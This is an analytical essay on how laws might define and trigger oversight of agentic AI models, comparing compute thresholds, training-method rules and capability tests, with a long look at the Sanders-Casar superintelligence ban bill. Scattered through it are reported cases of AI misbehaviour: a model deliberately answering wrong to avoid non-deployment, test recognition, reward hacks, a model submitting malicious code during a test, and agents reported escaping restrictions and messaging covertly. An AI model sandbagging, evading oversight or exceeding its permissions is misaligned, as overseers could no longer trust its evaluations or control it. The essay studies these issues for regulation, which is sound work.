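The standard setup allows a fair comparison, since each model gets the same help. The adapted setup is closer to how a customer or a thief would use the model, because people who want results build software to suit the model. The adapted score is better for a declaration duty, because the regulator wants to know what the model can do when skilled people use it, and a mistaken declaration leads only to some paperwork. But the developer is usually the one who knows how to adapt the setup, and a rule that counts the best score anyone has obtained gives the developer a reason not to look for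 a better one. A rule can weaken that incentive by fixing a minimum effort in advance, such as the number of attempts, the tools and the computation allowed for each task, and by letting the regulator's own testers go further.

METR's routine illustrates the effort needed to measure a model's autonomy. Its staff first try a new model on a small practice set, choose the software that lets it act, and fix failures unrelated to ability. They then run the full set and check whether the model had enough computation to finish. They also look for "reward hacks", in which the model satisfies the scoring program without doing the task, which would overstate its ability. The work usually takes at least one or two weeks. METR does not have the capacity to test every notable model, so a law that relied on it or a similar body would need to come with funding for much more of this work.

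### Models that recognize tests

Even a careful test setup assumes that the model is trying. Evidence that models can tell when they are being tested has grown steadily since 2025. According to the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report Anthropic published with the model in September 2025, the model said it suspected a test in about 13% of the conversations run by an automated auditor. In November 2026, three METR researchers compared 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as intended) with 36 tests of capability. Their study, published in METR's *Notes*, found that recent models are increasingly able to tell which kind of test they are in.

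The UK AI Security Institute's October 2026 report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, gives a practical example of this problem. During a cyber test in July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. The institute later replayed the scenario with several models. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. These results alone don't show how much of the improvement would carry over to real use. Telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real and unrelated person did not lower its rate of attacks, so the model's beliefs about the test may explain less than expected.

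A capability score is at risk when a model recognizes the test and also has a reason to do badly. A declaration duty could in principle supply such a reason, because a high score brings scrutiny. Recognition alone does not lower the score, and most models that notice a mathematics exam still try to pass it. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, found examples of deliberate underperformance. In one test, OpenAI's o3 came across a document stating that a model with too high a score in chemistry would not be deployed, and it gave some wrong answers on purpose. Across a wide range of tests for hidden misbehavior, including underperformance, o3 acted covertly about 13% of the time. Additional training cut this to 0.4%. The true improvement is probably smaller, because the trained model also referred more often to being tested, and the researchers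 showed that such awareness itself reduced the misbehavior.

These situations were artificial and built to provoke the behavior, but they show that a capability-based trigger can fail even when the developer is honest. They are not evidence that any developer's published scores are too low.

### What elicitation and outside testing can recover

The UK AI Security Institute ran the most direct trial of countermeasures in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (December 2025). One team prepared five models, some of which performed below their ability on certain tests. A second team tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably. Studying the models' answers was not enough, and methods that examined their internal workings looked promising but were unreliable.

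The second team had more success with further training. Training the underperforming models on a single correct demonstration of the task consistently restored their full performance. The same training sometimes improved honest models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been deliberately underperforming.

That ambiguity matters less to a regulator than it did to the players in the game. An official applying a declaration trigger does not need to know why the first score was low, as a prosecutor trying to punish sabotage would. The higher score is enough, because anyone who can train the model can easily bring out an ability that appears after one demonstration. The law could therefore require developers to report results after a small, specified amount of training on the test task, and treat those results as the model's capability. The US executive order's definition of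 a dual-use foundation model took a similar approach by covering models that someone could easily modify to perform dangerous tasks.

The models in the institute's experiment were built to imitate underperformance, and a more capable model that deliberately underperformed without being built to might respond differently. Cohen and colleagues' argument that sufficiently advanced planners cannot be safely tested is about such systems. The method also needs a task with a known correct answer. It suits software repair or a network of dummy machines, but not a six-month research project that no one has yet completed, because nobody can demonstrate the correct way to run it.

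Outside testers help with a different weakness, the developer's interest in the result. METR, which had less at stake, used Anthropic's own figures to calculate the value of 1.97 and to question the early warning threshold. Outside testers need the developer's cooperation or a legal right of access to train a model further, test it with its safeguards off, or examine an unreleased model used only inside the company. As with designation under the AI Act, the regulator also has to learn that the model exists before it can order tests.

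## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) on September 23, 2026. It would write abilities like those in the companies' frameworks into criminal law. Courts would decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, which companies now decide for themselves, and a person who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

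The bill has a permanent ban that depends on what a system can do and a temporary pause that depends on compute. The sponsors' summaries and press reports describe no condition based on how a developer trains a model.

### Two definitions and six traits

According to *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026), the bill defines superintelligence as a system that either exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

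The first definition became narrower during September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their plan before the bill's introduction, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. The introduced text requires a system to outperform people, so a system that only equals them would have been illegal under the summary but may be legal under the bill. The difference could already matter. On the day Sanders announced the plan, OpenAI released its model Astra, and the company's president said it might count as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). A court would also have to decide whose performance counts, since a model can outperform most adults at chemistry but still do worse than a chemist.

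The ban extends to systems that fall short of superintelligence. As Del Schlangen explained in Reason in November 2026, the bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and it lists six. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows even one of them, and deployment includes use inside a company. The list includes the following abilities, the last three of which come from Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026):

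- automating or greatly accelerating AI research and development
- getting around restrictions to hack into computers
- giving "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving humans
- modifying its own functions

The Act's trigger is capability-based, so a developer can't avoid it by relabeling its training. Distillation doesn't avoid it either, because the Act bans a small student model that can hack just as it bans the teacher model.

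Some of the traits are very broad. A poker program deceives humans whenever it bluffs, and an office agent that edits its own instruction file arguably modifies its own functions. Whether the bill covers them depends on how a court reads "could lead to." If every listed trait counts automatically, the poker program is illegal. If the prosecutor must also show that the program's bluffing could lead to superintelligence, the program is legal, but trials over more advanced systems would depend on a forecast that AI researchers dispute.

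### The pause and the plans that follow it

The pause covers systems trained on 10^25 or more operations, according to Stan, which cites the sponsors' section-by-section summary. It would begin immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Any company that builds or sells advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. According to Roll Call, the department's rules would have to require companies to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment.

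The bill's declaration duty is to file a pre-development plan. If the duty applies to the same systems as the pause, its trigger is a compute threshold, equal to the one the European Union uses for its presumption and a tenth of California's. A company could check before training whether it had to file. The department could use its rules to ask for the planned tasks, rewards and tools, so it would know about any agentic training in advance.

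The ban and the filing duty would then cover different models. A company that trained a hacking agent with 10^24 operations would not have to file a plan, although possessing the agent would be a crime. The department would have to learn about the agent from a whistleblower, an incident or its own investigation. A lower filing threshold for models that a developer trains to take actions would reduce this gap.

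### The sponsors' case

Sanders and Casar base their case for the ban mainly on recent failures. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their systems had escaped human control and hacked into other companies. In one case, which OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice, more than 1,000 of its agents found a way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions.

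The sponsors also note that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to stop or pause if their technology outpaced their safeguards, and say that none has taken meaningful steps to keep that promise. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise supports the complaint. Casar told reporters that letting companies make voluntary commitments according to their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry."

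Several employees of AI companies support the bill. Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes a safety researcher at OpenAI who thinks that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that nobody should be playing such games. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but called for a more measured approach.

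The incidents are good evidence that companies need outside supervision, but weaker evidence about which trigger to use. OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing for almost two weeks, so no notice filed before training could have reported it. To address this, the bill proposes a department that would monitor frontier systems throughout their existence and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities.

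### Traits that existing models already have

Schlangen's main objection is that the bill would outlaw AI that companies already use. The evidence is the sponsors' September press release, which said that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI." The bill lists both traits, and either one is enough for the ban to apply.

The hacking trait makes this objection hard to answer. The research trait leaves more room for argument, because a court might apply it only to systems that automate the whole process of AI research. "Greatly accelerate" is even vaguer. Schlangen notes that people could dispute whether it covers the doubling that METR estimated at Anthropic in November.

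The sponsors could reply that they mean to stop these models. That aim would be consistent with the pause on development, but the ban on possession goes further because it would also take existing models out of service. The aim is also in some tension with Casar's statements to Roll Call that the bill would not pause all AI and that he is excited about possible medical breakthroughs. A narrow program that reads X-rays would probably be unaffected, but a hospital laboratory that relies on a leading company's general model would lose access to it if the model could also hack.

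Schlangen also objects that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In criminal law, a reckless person knows of a serious risk and ignores it. This standard has an advantage over the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill, which punished only intentional sabotage of test scores, because a developer who suspected that its model could hack and avoided testing it might be reckless.

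Under the ban, a high test score is evidence that the developer possesses an illegal system, whereas under a declaration duty it would only require the developer to file a notice. The ban therefore gives developers a much stronger reason to test lightly and early, before they have any suspicions that they would be ignoring. A drafter could weaken this incentive by protecting developers who promptly report a banned trait and follow the department's instructions for removing it.

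Criminal penalties also make vague wording riskier for the government. American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, and they tend to resolve real doubts about a criminal law's meaning in the defendant's favor. A phrase like "greatly accelerate" would be easier to defend in a rule that required a report or imposed a modest civil fine.

### Marcus's objection to a permanent ban

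Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticizes AI companies, objected to the bill on the day it was announced, almost three weeks before its introduction. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) supports a new AI agency and accepts that a temporary pause, perhaps lasting years, may be necessary. He opposes "a permanent, unilateral ban on all research into superhuman AI" because he thinks it is too broad and would leave the United States behind. He also thinks it neglects present harms and relies on a naive view of benchmarking, which is complicated enough that authoritarians could exploit the rules.

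The bill partly addresses his complaint about unilateral action by directing the government to seek international agreements, but the domestic ban would take effect without them. His point about benchmarks is stronger. GPT-6.2 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 showed that a score can depend heavily on the setup, so an official who could choose the setup could often determine the verdict.

Marcus prefers wording by Anthony Aguirre, whose tiers sort systems by autonomy, generality and intelligence. Under it, developers could keep building narrow tools, as well as systems they can reasonably expect to be well below the current frontier in software development, hacking and autonomous ability. Before building systems that combine more intelligence, generality and autonomy, they would have to show a capable independent authority, with high assurance, that they can control those systems.

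A developer could apply a test of reasonable expectation before training, when there is nothing to measure yet. It would have to examine its own plans, and a large program of agentic training would be strong evidence that it expected a more autonomous system. The reference point would also move with the frontier, as it does in the EU's AI Act. However, developers differ in what they expect, and one that wanted to avoid the rule could keep its forecasts modest.

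### A narrower ban on recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is when AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. In early November 2026, the day after METR published its estimate for Anthropic, Casar posted "Ban RSI." According to Reason, he then told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" against RSI would be a priority in the new Congress and might attract Republican support. Representative Ro Khanna of California had already announced a broader package that included a temporary ban on "recursive AI," according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026).

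When asked on the podcast how his ban would work, Casar pointed to the September bill. That bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once, without defining it, so a narrower bill would need its own definition. A loose definition would cover ordinary work, such as repeated rounds of rejection fine-tuning.

The bill's first precursor trait is an obvious place to start, but the ability it describes depends partly on who has the model. A model that greatly speeds up research at a company with 100,000 chips may do little for a university group that has eight and spends most of its time waiting to use them. A definition could instead use the measured pace of progress, as Anthropic's threshold does. But METR's analyses of that pace varied so much that the same evidence could put a company on either side of a limit of two.

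A third possibility is for the law to define the activity and apply when a developer lets AI systems choose the design, data or training procedure of another model and start the training without a person's approval. This trigger is method-based, although the method is a way of organizing research and not a training technique. The developer would know in advance whether it planned to work this way, and an inspector could check the records of who or what started each run.

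A company could evade the law by having an employee approve hundreds of AI-designed experiments a day without reading them. If the law dropped the approval condition and covered all substantial use of AI in designing models, it would cover most leading developers. That would be disruptive for a ban but acceptable for a declaration duty, since the regulator would want to hear from those developers anyway.

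### Why a definition based on catastrophe acts too late

The second definition of superintelligence in the Sanders-Casar bill, the ability to destroy or disempower humanity, has a problem that Hernandez (2025) described a year earlier in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*. Hernandez argues against bans on whatever AI "could lead to human extinction" because nobody can prove an offense defined by its outcome until that outcome has happened, and after extinction no one would be left to enforce the law.

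A law against systems that *could* cause a catastrophe applies before they do so, but the regulator must then prove that a system has that ability. Only a successful attempt would prove conclusively that a system can overthrow humanity. Any other evidence supports only a prediction, which the developer's experts can contest while the system keeps running. MIRI's draft treaty defines superintelligence in nearly the same way as the Act does but avoids this difficulty by enforcing compute limits.

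Hernandez would regulate the conditions that make a catastrophe possible, and she gives examples from other fields. European data protection law lets regulators fine a company for poor security even if nobody has broken in. American export controls penalize a company for supplying restricted software without a license, whatever it intended. She wants the same strict liability for AI, with no need to prove intent.

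She also answers Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who had pointed out that courts cope with vague definitions all the time. In her view, society can absorb a court's mistake about whether a killing was murder or manslaughter, but not a mistake about a system that could end civilization. Prison also discourages people from testing the limits of ordinary criminal law. She expected a ban on AGI to copy the EU's AI Act, whose list of prohibited practices allows companies to build such systems internally and relies mainly on fines. Companies would treat the ban like tax law, obeying its letter while avoiding perhaps 80% of what it was supposed to achieve.

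The Sanders-Casar bill avoids part of this because it covers development and internal use and includes prison sentences. It follows her advice to ban precursors, but not her advice to define them precisely. She suggests autonomous replication, large-scale resource acquisition and systematic deception only as examples of what a law might name.

### Weighing plutonium and measuring autonomy

Hernandez uses nuclear arms control as her model. She writes that it relied on exact figures, such as 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that carry 500 kg over 300 km, rather than banning "whatever weapons might end humanity."

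The history is a better argument for a declaration duty than for a ban. The 8 kg figure is the International Atomic Energy Agency's "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. Inspectors use it to decide how much missing material they must be able to detect. It is not a limit on possession, and Japan lawfully holds tonnes of plutonium because it declares the material and lets inspectors check it. The missile figures come from an export-control arrangement among supplier countries, not a treaty.

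The 8 kg figure isn't a natural boundary either, since the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg. It works as a threshold because two laboratories that weigh the same metal get almost the same result, so an inspector and a government can agree on the amount even when they disagree about policy.

Autonomy has no agreed unit of measurement. METR's time horizon comes closest because it is expressed in hours. But a weighing scale with the same relative error as METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 could read 8 kg of plutonium as anywhere from 3.5 to 44 kg. Deception is even harder to measure, since there is no standard way to count lies or compare one large lie with several small ones.

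Plutonium is also an ingredient, and its closest equivalent in AI is compute. Hernandez warns against compute thresholds because companies would optimize against them, yet her best example is a threshold on a physical input. Compute is easier to replace than plutonium. A weapon builder short of plutonium needs highly enriched uranium, which inspectors also track, while an AI developer short of training compute can use distillation, better algorithms or more compute when the model runs, which most rules track poorly or not at all.

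The missile figures are a better precedent for a capability-based trigger because they describe what a finished system can do. Engineers can calculate a missile's range from its engines, fuel and weight, so a government gains little by keeping a test flight short. However, no comparable formula predicts how long an AI agent can work alone.

Autonomous replication could probably come closest to a bright line among Hernandez's examples. Testers can see whether an agent has copied its weights to another computer and started the copy. The law would still have to specify the computer's defenses, the agent's tools and budget, and the number of attempts. Suppose a rule applied to any agent that succeeded at least once in 20 attempts. An agent with a 5% chance of success on each independent attempt would fail all 20, and so escape the rule, about 36% of the time. With 60 attempts, that would fall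 to about 5%. A precise rule would give developers certainty, but it would still depend on the agent trying to succeed.

### The earlier Senate bill on testing

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) in September 2025. According to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), the bill defines an advanced system as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Developers would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing program. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would be outside this program but subject to the Sanders-Casar pause.

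According to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), the duty to participate extends to anyone who starts a training run above the threshold. Developers would have to hand over whatever the department requested, including code, training data, weights and training details. Nobody could deploy a covered system without complying, and violations would cost at least $1 million a day. The department could therefore find agentic training in the code even if the developer called it something else, provided the model was large enough.

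The bill also describes dangerous abilities, but uses them to direct the tests, not to decide who must take part. It defines superintelligence partly by the ability to operate autonomously for long periods in open-ended environments. Its list of adverse incidents includes "scheming behavior," such as a system hiding its true capabilities. The program would also include blind evaluations. An imprecise definition matters less here, because a developer cannot avoid the program by arguing that its model lacks the ability.

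The drawback is that the definition doesn't cover small, capable agents. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition by rule, which might add a lower threshold for agentic training, but Congress would have to approve it, according to Congress Docket. The bill was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced and has not advanced since. It and the Sanders-Casar bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. If the sponsors reintroduce them, they will have to decide whether to keep the same definitions.

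## The designs compared on the same models

The definitions in these laws and proposals are easiest to compare when they all face the same cases. Take three invented language models:

- Model A used 2 × 10^26 FLOP of pre-training and had no agentic training. It answers questions very well but is clumsy with tools.
- Model B used 3 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training and 5 × 10^24 of agentic reinforcement learning, 3.5 × 10^25 in total. It can do long tasks alone.
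- Model C used 8 × 10^24 FLOP in total, and its developer trained it to imitate transcripts of B at work. It acts almost as well as B.

Assume that three different companies built models A, B and C, that each company has annual revenue above $500 million and sells its model in the EU, and that 10^18 FLOP costs $1. At that price, A cost $200 million to train, B $35 million and C $8 million. C's total includes the computation that generated the transcripts.

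In the table, "yes" and "no" follow from the training figures and the declared method, while "likely", "unlikely" and "unclear" are judgments.

| Trigger | A | B | C | When the developer knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 rules: Executive Order 14110 (interim), SB 1047 (final), SB 53, RAISE Act (both versions), Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Yes | No | No | Before training |
| 10^25 rules: EU presumption, Sanders-Casar pause | Yes | Yes | No | Before training |
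| 10^26, or 10^24 with post-training for heavy inference | Yes | Likely | Likely | Before training |
| Center for AI Policy bill of 2024, medium level | Yes | Yes | Likely | Before training |
| Center for AI Policy bill of 2025 | No | No | No | Before training |
| Draft treaty (declare above 10^22, forbid above 10^24) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Before training |
| Aguirre's compute report | Yes | Yes | Yes | Before training, but C needs B's figures |
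| SB 1047, May 2024 text | Yes | Likely | Unclear | Before training, by forecast |
| Rule naming reinforcement learning | No | Yes | No | Before training |
| Functional description of agentic training | No | Yes | Unclear | Before training |
| Cohen and colleagues' planning agents | Unlikely | Likely | Unclear | Before training, once a regulator sets the resource limit |
| Aguirre's tiers that require registration | Unclear | Likely | Likely | By forecast, confirmed after tests |
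| Executive Order 14110, broad definition | Unclear | Likely | Likely | After tests |
| EU high-impact capabilities | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | After tests or designation |
| Sanders-Casar precursor traits | Unclear | Likely | Likely | After tests, perhaps after a trial |
| Time horizon of eight hours | Unlikely | Likely | Unclear | After tests |

This comparison omits a few triggers because facts about a single model cannot show whether they are met. Anthropic's threshold for AI research depends on the pace of a whole company, and Osogami's limit depends on how long customers let an agent act. A rule on self-improvement would depend on who or what designed the training.

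### Why model C escapes most of the rules

Model A ranks highest by compute, followed by B and then C, but A is the least able to act and B the most. The six rules that start at 10^26 FLOP therefore cover A and miss B and C, which are both agents.

Total compute is a poor indicator of agency because agentic training can be a small part of it, and in B's case it is 14%. If A's developer later gave A the same 5 × 10^24 FLOP of agentic training, A's total would rise by only 2.5% and cross no new threshold in the table. The developer would already have filed any notice required because of A's compute, so a regulator that received only a FLOP figure might never learn that A had become an agent.

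The method-based rules separate A from B cleanly, and B's developer can apply them before training starts. It is unclear whether they cover C. If C's developer used all of B's transcripts, nothing in C's own training measured success at a task. If the developer kept only the transcripts in which B succeeded, success did decide what C learned, and a functional description might cover it. A drafter could remove the doubt by extending the rule to models trained on an agent's recorded actions. That clause would need to set a minimum amount of such data, because ordinary web text now includes some output from agents.

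Only two triggers clearly cover C. The draft treaty covers it because the treaty's limits are very low. Aguirre's reporting rule covers it by adding the compute of its teacher, B, to C's own, for a total of 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP, but C's developer would have to get the figure for B from a competitor. New York's original RAISE Act explicitly addressed distillation but would not have covered C, because it applied to students of models above 10^26 FLOP and B is below that.

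C is also close enough to the European threshold for measurement error to matter. Under the European Commission's 30% tolerance, C's developer could report 8 × 10^24 in good faith when the true figure was 1.04 × 10^25. The Commission's *Article 52* also requires it to publish a list of models with systemic risk. A and B would normally be on the list, but C would not unless the Commission designated it or found that it matched the most advanced models.

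Under the May 2024 text of SB 1047, whether C meets the definition depends on when it is trained. If better algorithms halve the compute needed every nine months, a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP will match a mid-2024 model trained with 10^26 FLOP in about March 2027. A developer training C today could argue that it is just outside the definition, but that argument would no longer be available to a developer repeating the work next summer.

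C's developer could also make up some of the remaining difference from B without more training. *Beyond Training* illustrates this with an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it can make repeated attempts or reason for longer.

The capability-based rows mostly group B with C and separate them from A, as a rule about agents should. Most of the judgment calls are also in these rows. Once B existed, its developer would have to decide how reliably it must finish an eight-hour task, or whether its skill at hacking "could lead to" superintelligence.

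### Either condition or both

Since method misses some agents and capability misses others, a drafter may want to use both. The result depends heavily on whether the conditions are alternatives or joint requirements. Suppose that a method trigger catches 70% of agentic models and a capability trigger catches 60%, and that a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more or less likely. Out of 100 agentic models:

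| | Capability trigger catches | Capability trigger misses |
|---|---|---|
| Method trigger catches | 0.7 × 0.6 = 42 | 0.7 × 0.4 = 28 |
| Method trigger misses | 0.3 × 0.6 = 18 | 0.3 × 0.4 = 12 |

A rule that applies when either condition holds covers 88% of the models, all but the last 12. A rule that requires both conditions covers 42%, fewer than either trigger alone.

The independence assumption is generous. A developer that wants to avoid declaring will probably relabel its training and also test the model weakly. Suppose that 25 of the 100 models come from such developers. The method trigger catches 10% of these and the capability trigger 15%. Among the other 75, the rates are 90% and 75%. The overall rates are still 70% and 60%:

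- Method: 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 10% = 70%
- Capability: 0.75 × 75% + 0.25 × 15% = 60%

Among the 75 models from cooperative developers, the either-or rule now misses 10% × 25%, or 2.5%. Among the 25 from evasive developers, it misses 90% × 85%, or 76.5%, so it catches fewer than a quarter of them. Overall, it catches 79% of the models instead of 88%. Adding the capability trigger gains 9 models, half as many as in the simple calculation. In the extreme case, where the capability trigger catches only models that the method trigger also catches, the gain is zero.

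Either-or rules also produce more false alarms. Suppose there are 900 other models that nobody trained to act. The method trigger wrongly covers 5% of them, perhaps because someone reads "multi-step" too broadly, and the capability trigger wrongly covers 10%. With independent errors:

| Design | Agentic models caught, of 100 | Other models covered, of 900 | Share of declarations that are false alarms |
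|---|---|---|---|
| Method alone | 70 | 45 | 39% |
| Capability alone | 60 | 90 | 60% |
| Either | 88 | about 131 | 60% |
| Both | 42 | about 5 | 10% |

A trigger that applies when a model meets either the method or the capability test catches 18 more agents than the method test alone, but also about 86 more ordinary models, which is nearly five false alarms for each additional agent. When the calculation includes the evasive developers, the ratio rises to between nine and ten. That many false alarms could be acceptable if the trigger only requires developers to file a short form, but hardly if it imposes a ban.

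### Presumptions and sequences

A law could presume that any model above 10^24 FLOP is agentic and put the burden of proof on the developer to rebut this. The rule would initially cover all three models, but A's developer could exempt its model by opening its training records. The developer would have to prove what each training stage did, so renaming a stage would not help. If the evidence was missing or ambiguous, the duty to declare would remain.

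The strictness of the presumption depends on what a developer must show to rebut it. If showing *either* that it did no agentic training *or* that the model tests poorly is enough, the duty applies only to models that had agentic training and test well. On the independent figures above, that rule catches 42% of the agentic models over the compute line. If the developer must show *both*, the duty applies to models that had agentic training or test well, and the rule catches 88%. The EU's presumption concerns general capability, so A's developer would still have to argue that A fell short of the most advanced models.

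The cost falls on developers like A's. Every ordinary model above the line needs a rebuttal, and the authority needs staff to read it.

A sequential design screens models by compute, then requires developers to declare their training methods, then tests capability. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, like Heim and Koessler, treats compute as a first filter. With a screen at 10^24 FLOP, the developers of all three models would fill in a form on their training methods. B's developer would report reinforcement learning, and C's would report imitation of another model's transcripts if the form asked where the training data came from. The regulator could then give B and C long agent tests straight away and test A more lightly.

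The share of agentic models that a staged design covers depends on whether a model must pass every stage before any duty applies. Suppose the screen catches 95 of 100 agentic models. If a model must then meet both the method condition and the capability condition, the sequence catches 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 40%, which is less than the two-part joint requirement catches. If every developer whose model the screen catches must declare, the duty covers 95%, and the later stages only determine what happens after the declaration.

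A developer could still relabel its training to avoid the agent tests, but random testing would make this riskier. Of the 95 models above the screen, about 28 would be declared as having no agentic training. If the regulator tested a quarter of these and its tests caught 60% of the agents, each developer that relabeled would face a 15% chance of discovery. Whether that deters anyone depends on the penalty for a false declaration. The text of California's SB 53 in AGORA forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk but exempts reasonable ones made in good faith. A developer with an honest-sounding argument that its training was ordinary fine-tuning might well qualify for the exemption.

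### Using capability tests to reset compute thresholds

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests using a broad set of capability tests to adjust a compute threshold meant to stop dangerous training. When a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than earlier models needed, the regulator would lower the threshold. The paper rejects capability tests as the main trigger because no test covers dangers that nobody has thought of.

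Suppose the reference level is the performance of a 10^26 FLOP model from 2024, and B is the first model to reach it with less compute. The threshold would then fall to 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Al Ramiah and colleagues also advise a substantial safety margin because tests are imprecise, and a factor of two would lower the threshold to about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

This use of tests is much less vulnerable to sandbagging than a capability-based trigger. The regulator needs only one good result from any company, so a developer that understates its own model's score gains little if another company's model, trained with similar compute, scores well.

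If C reached the reference level, though, the threshold would drop to 8 × 10^24 and begin to cover weaker models that had used the same compute without a teacher. If the regulator also counted the compute used to train B, C's total would be 4.3 × 10^25 and C would not lower the threshold. The regulator would then have to count compute the same way when applying the new threshold, or C would fall below it.

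Another weakness is that the threshold goes out of date between reviews. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every nine months, a threshold that is right at an annual review will be about 2.5 times too high just before the next one. With a review every six months, it will be about 1.6 times too high.

The regulator also has to decide what the threshold should capture. A threshold meant to capture a fixed level of ability has to fall over time, while one meant to capture the most advanced models, like the EU's, has to rise as developers spend more. So far, the pressure has mostly been to raise thresholds. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would soon pass the European threshold, and that the Commission had not committed to the update that experts and EU governments wanted. The Center for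 Data Innovation, a technology policy group, makes a similar complaint about the 10^26 FLOP threshold, citing a projection by Epoch AI that roughly 30 notable models will exceed it by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. It also points out that distillation can produce high capability without a large training run. The first complaint calls for a higher threshold and the second for a lower one, so a single number cannot address both, but a higher general threshold combined with a lower one for agentic training could.

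Al Ramiah and colleagues do not specify which tests to use. For agents, the tests would have to include long tasks that require tools. On a general-knowledge test, B might do no better than a chatbot trained with the same compute, and the threshold would then stay the same.

### Checking what developers declare

All these designs assume the declared figures are true. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the European, American and British approaches all relied on compute figures from developers. None had an independent technical way to check the figures, find undisclosed training runs, or detect developers using distillation or split-up training to stay under a threshold.

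The European position has improved somewhat since Ansari wrote in April 2026, because the Commission's enforcement powers now include testing models before release (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But testing a finished model does not reveal how much compute went into it, and the unit that does the evaluations had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

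Ansari rates 20 hardware-based mechanisms by how close they are to use. These four bear most directly on a declaration duty:

| Check | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' billing and usage records | Usable now | Miss a developer's own chips and work split among providers |
| Software that recognizes AI training from power and network use | Usable now with cooperative customers | Nobody has systematically tested it against deliberate disguise |
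| Electricity monitoring | Usable now, coarsely | Cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing |
| Counters on the chips | Needs research | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then about 4 more to spread |

The recognition software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but if training is rare, most of the jobs it flags could be something else. If 1% of 10,000 computing jobs were AI training, and the software were right 95% of the time about both kinds of job, it would flag 95 training jobs and 495 others. A regulator could reduce the number of false alarms by looking only at very large jobs.

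A is much easier to find than B or C because its training run is much larger. Executive Order 14110 set a separate reporting condition for computing clusters, which Ansari gives as more than 10^20 operations per second together with fast networking. At exactly that speed, a cluster would need 23 days to train A, four days to train B (including 14 hours for its agentic stage) and 22 hours to train C. The best outside evidence of C might be the records of B's developer, which would show that somebody had bought an enormous number of transcripts.

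None of these checks can show whether a training run rewarded success at multi-step tasks. The independent audits that Brundage and colleagues propose could, because auditors would see the training process. They recommend that the leading developers aim in the near term for a level of audit that relies less on the company's own statements, and that major changes, such as a new release, prompt a fresh review. An audit of A would then expire if its developer added agentic training. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but the legislature dropped the requirement in response to opponents, according to the California Assembly's *SB53 APCP Analysis September 2025* (2025).

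Independent testing matters most for the evasive developers in the earlier calculation, where the either-or rule caught only 79% of agentic models because developers that relabeled also tested weakly. If the regulator ran the tests itself and caught 60% of the evasive developers' models instead of 15%, the rule would catch 89% of agentic models overall and 64% of the evasive developers' models, up from 23.5%. Checking one of the two conditions therefore restores most of the value of having both, and testing a model may be easier than auditing its training history. The regulator must still know that the model exists, and a compute screen is the cheapest way to find most of these models.

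### Supercomputers and crops

Regulators have faced the same choices with other technologies. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* recounts that the Clinton administration kept revising US export limits on supercomputers as ordinary machines reached them, to avoid harming American computer makers. The speed measure used to set the limits later became obsolete.

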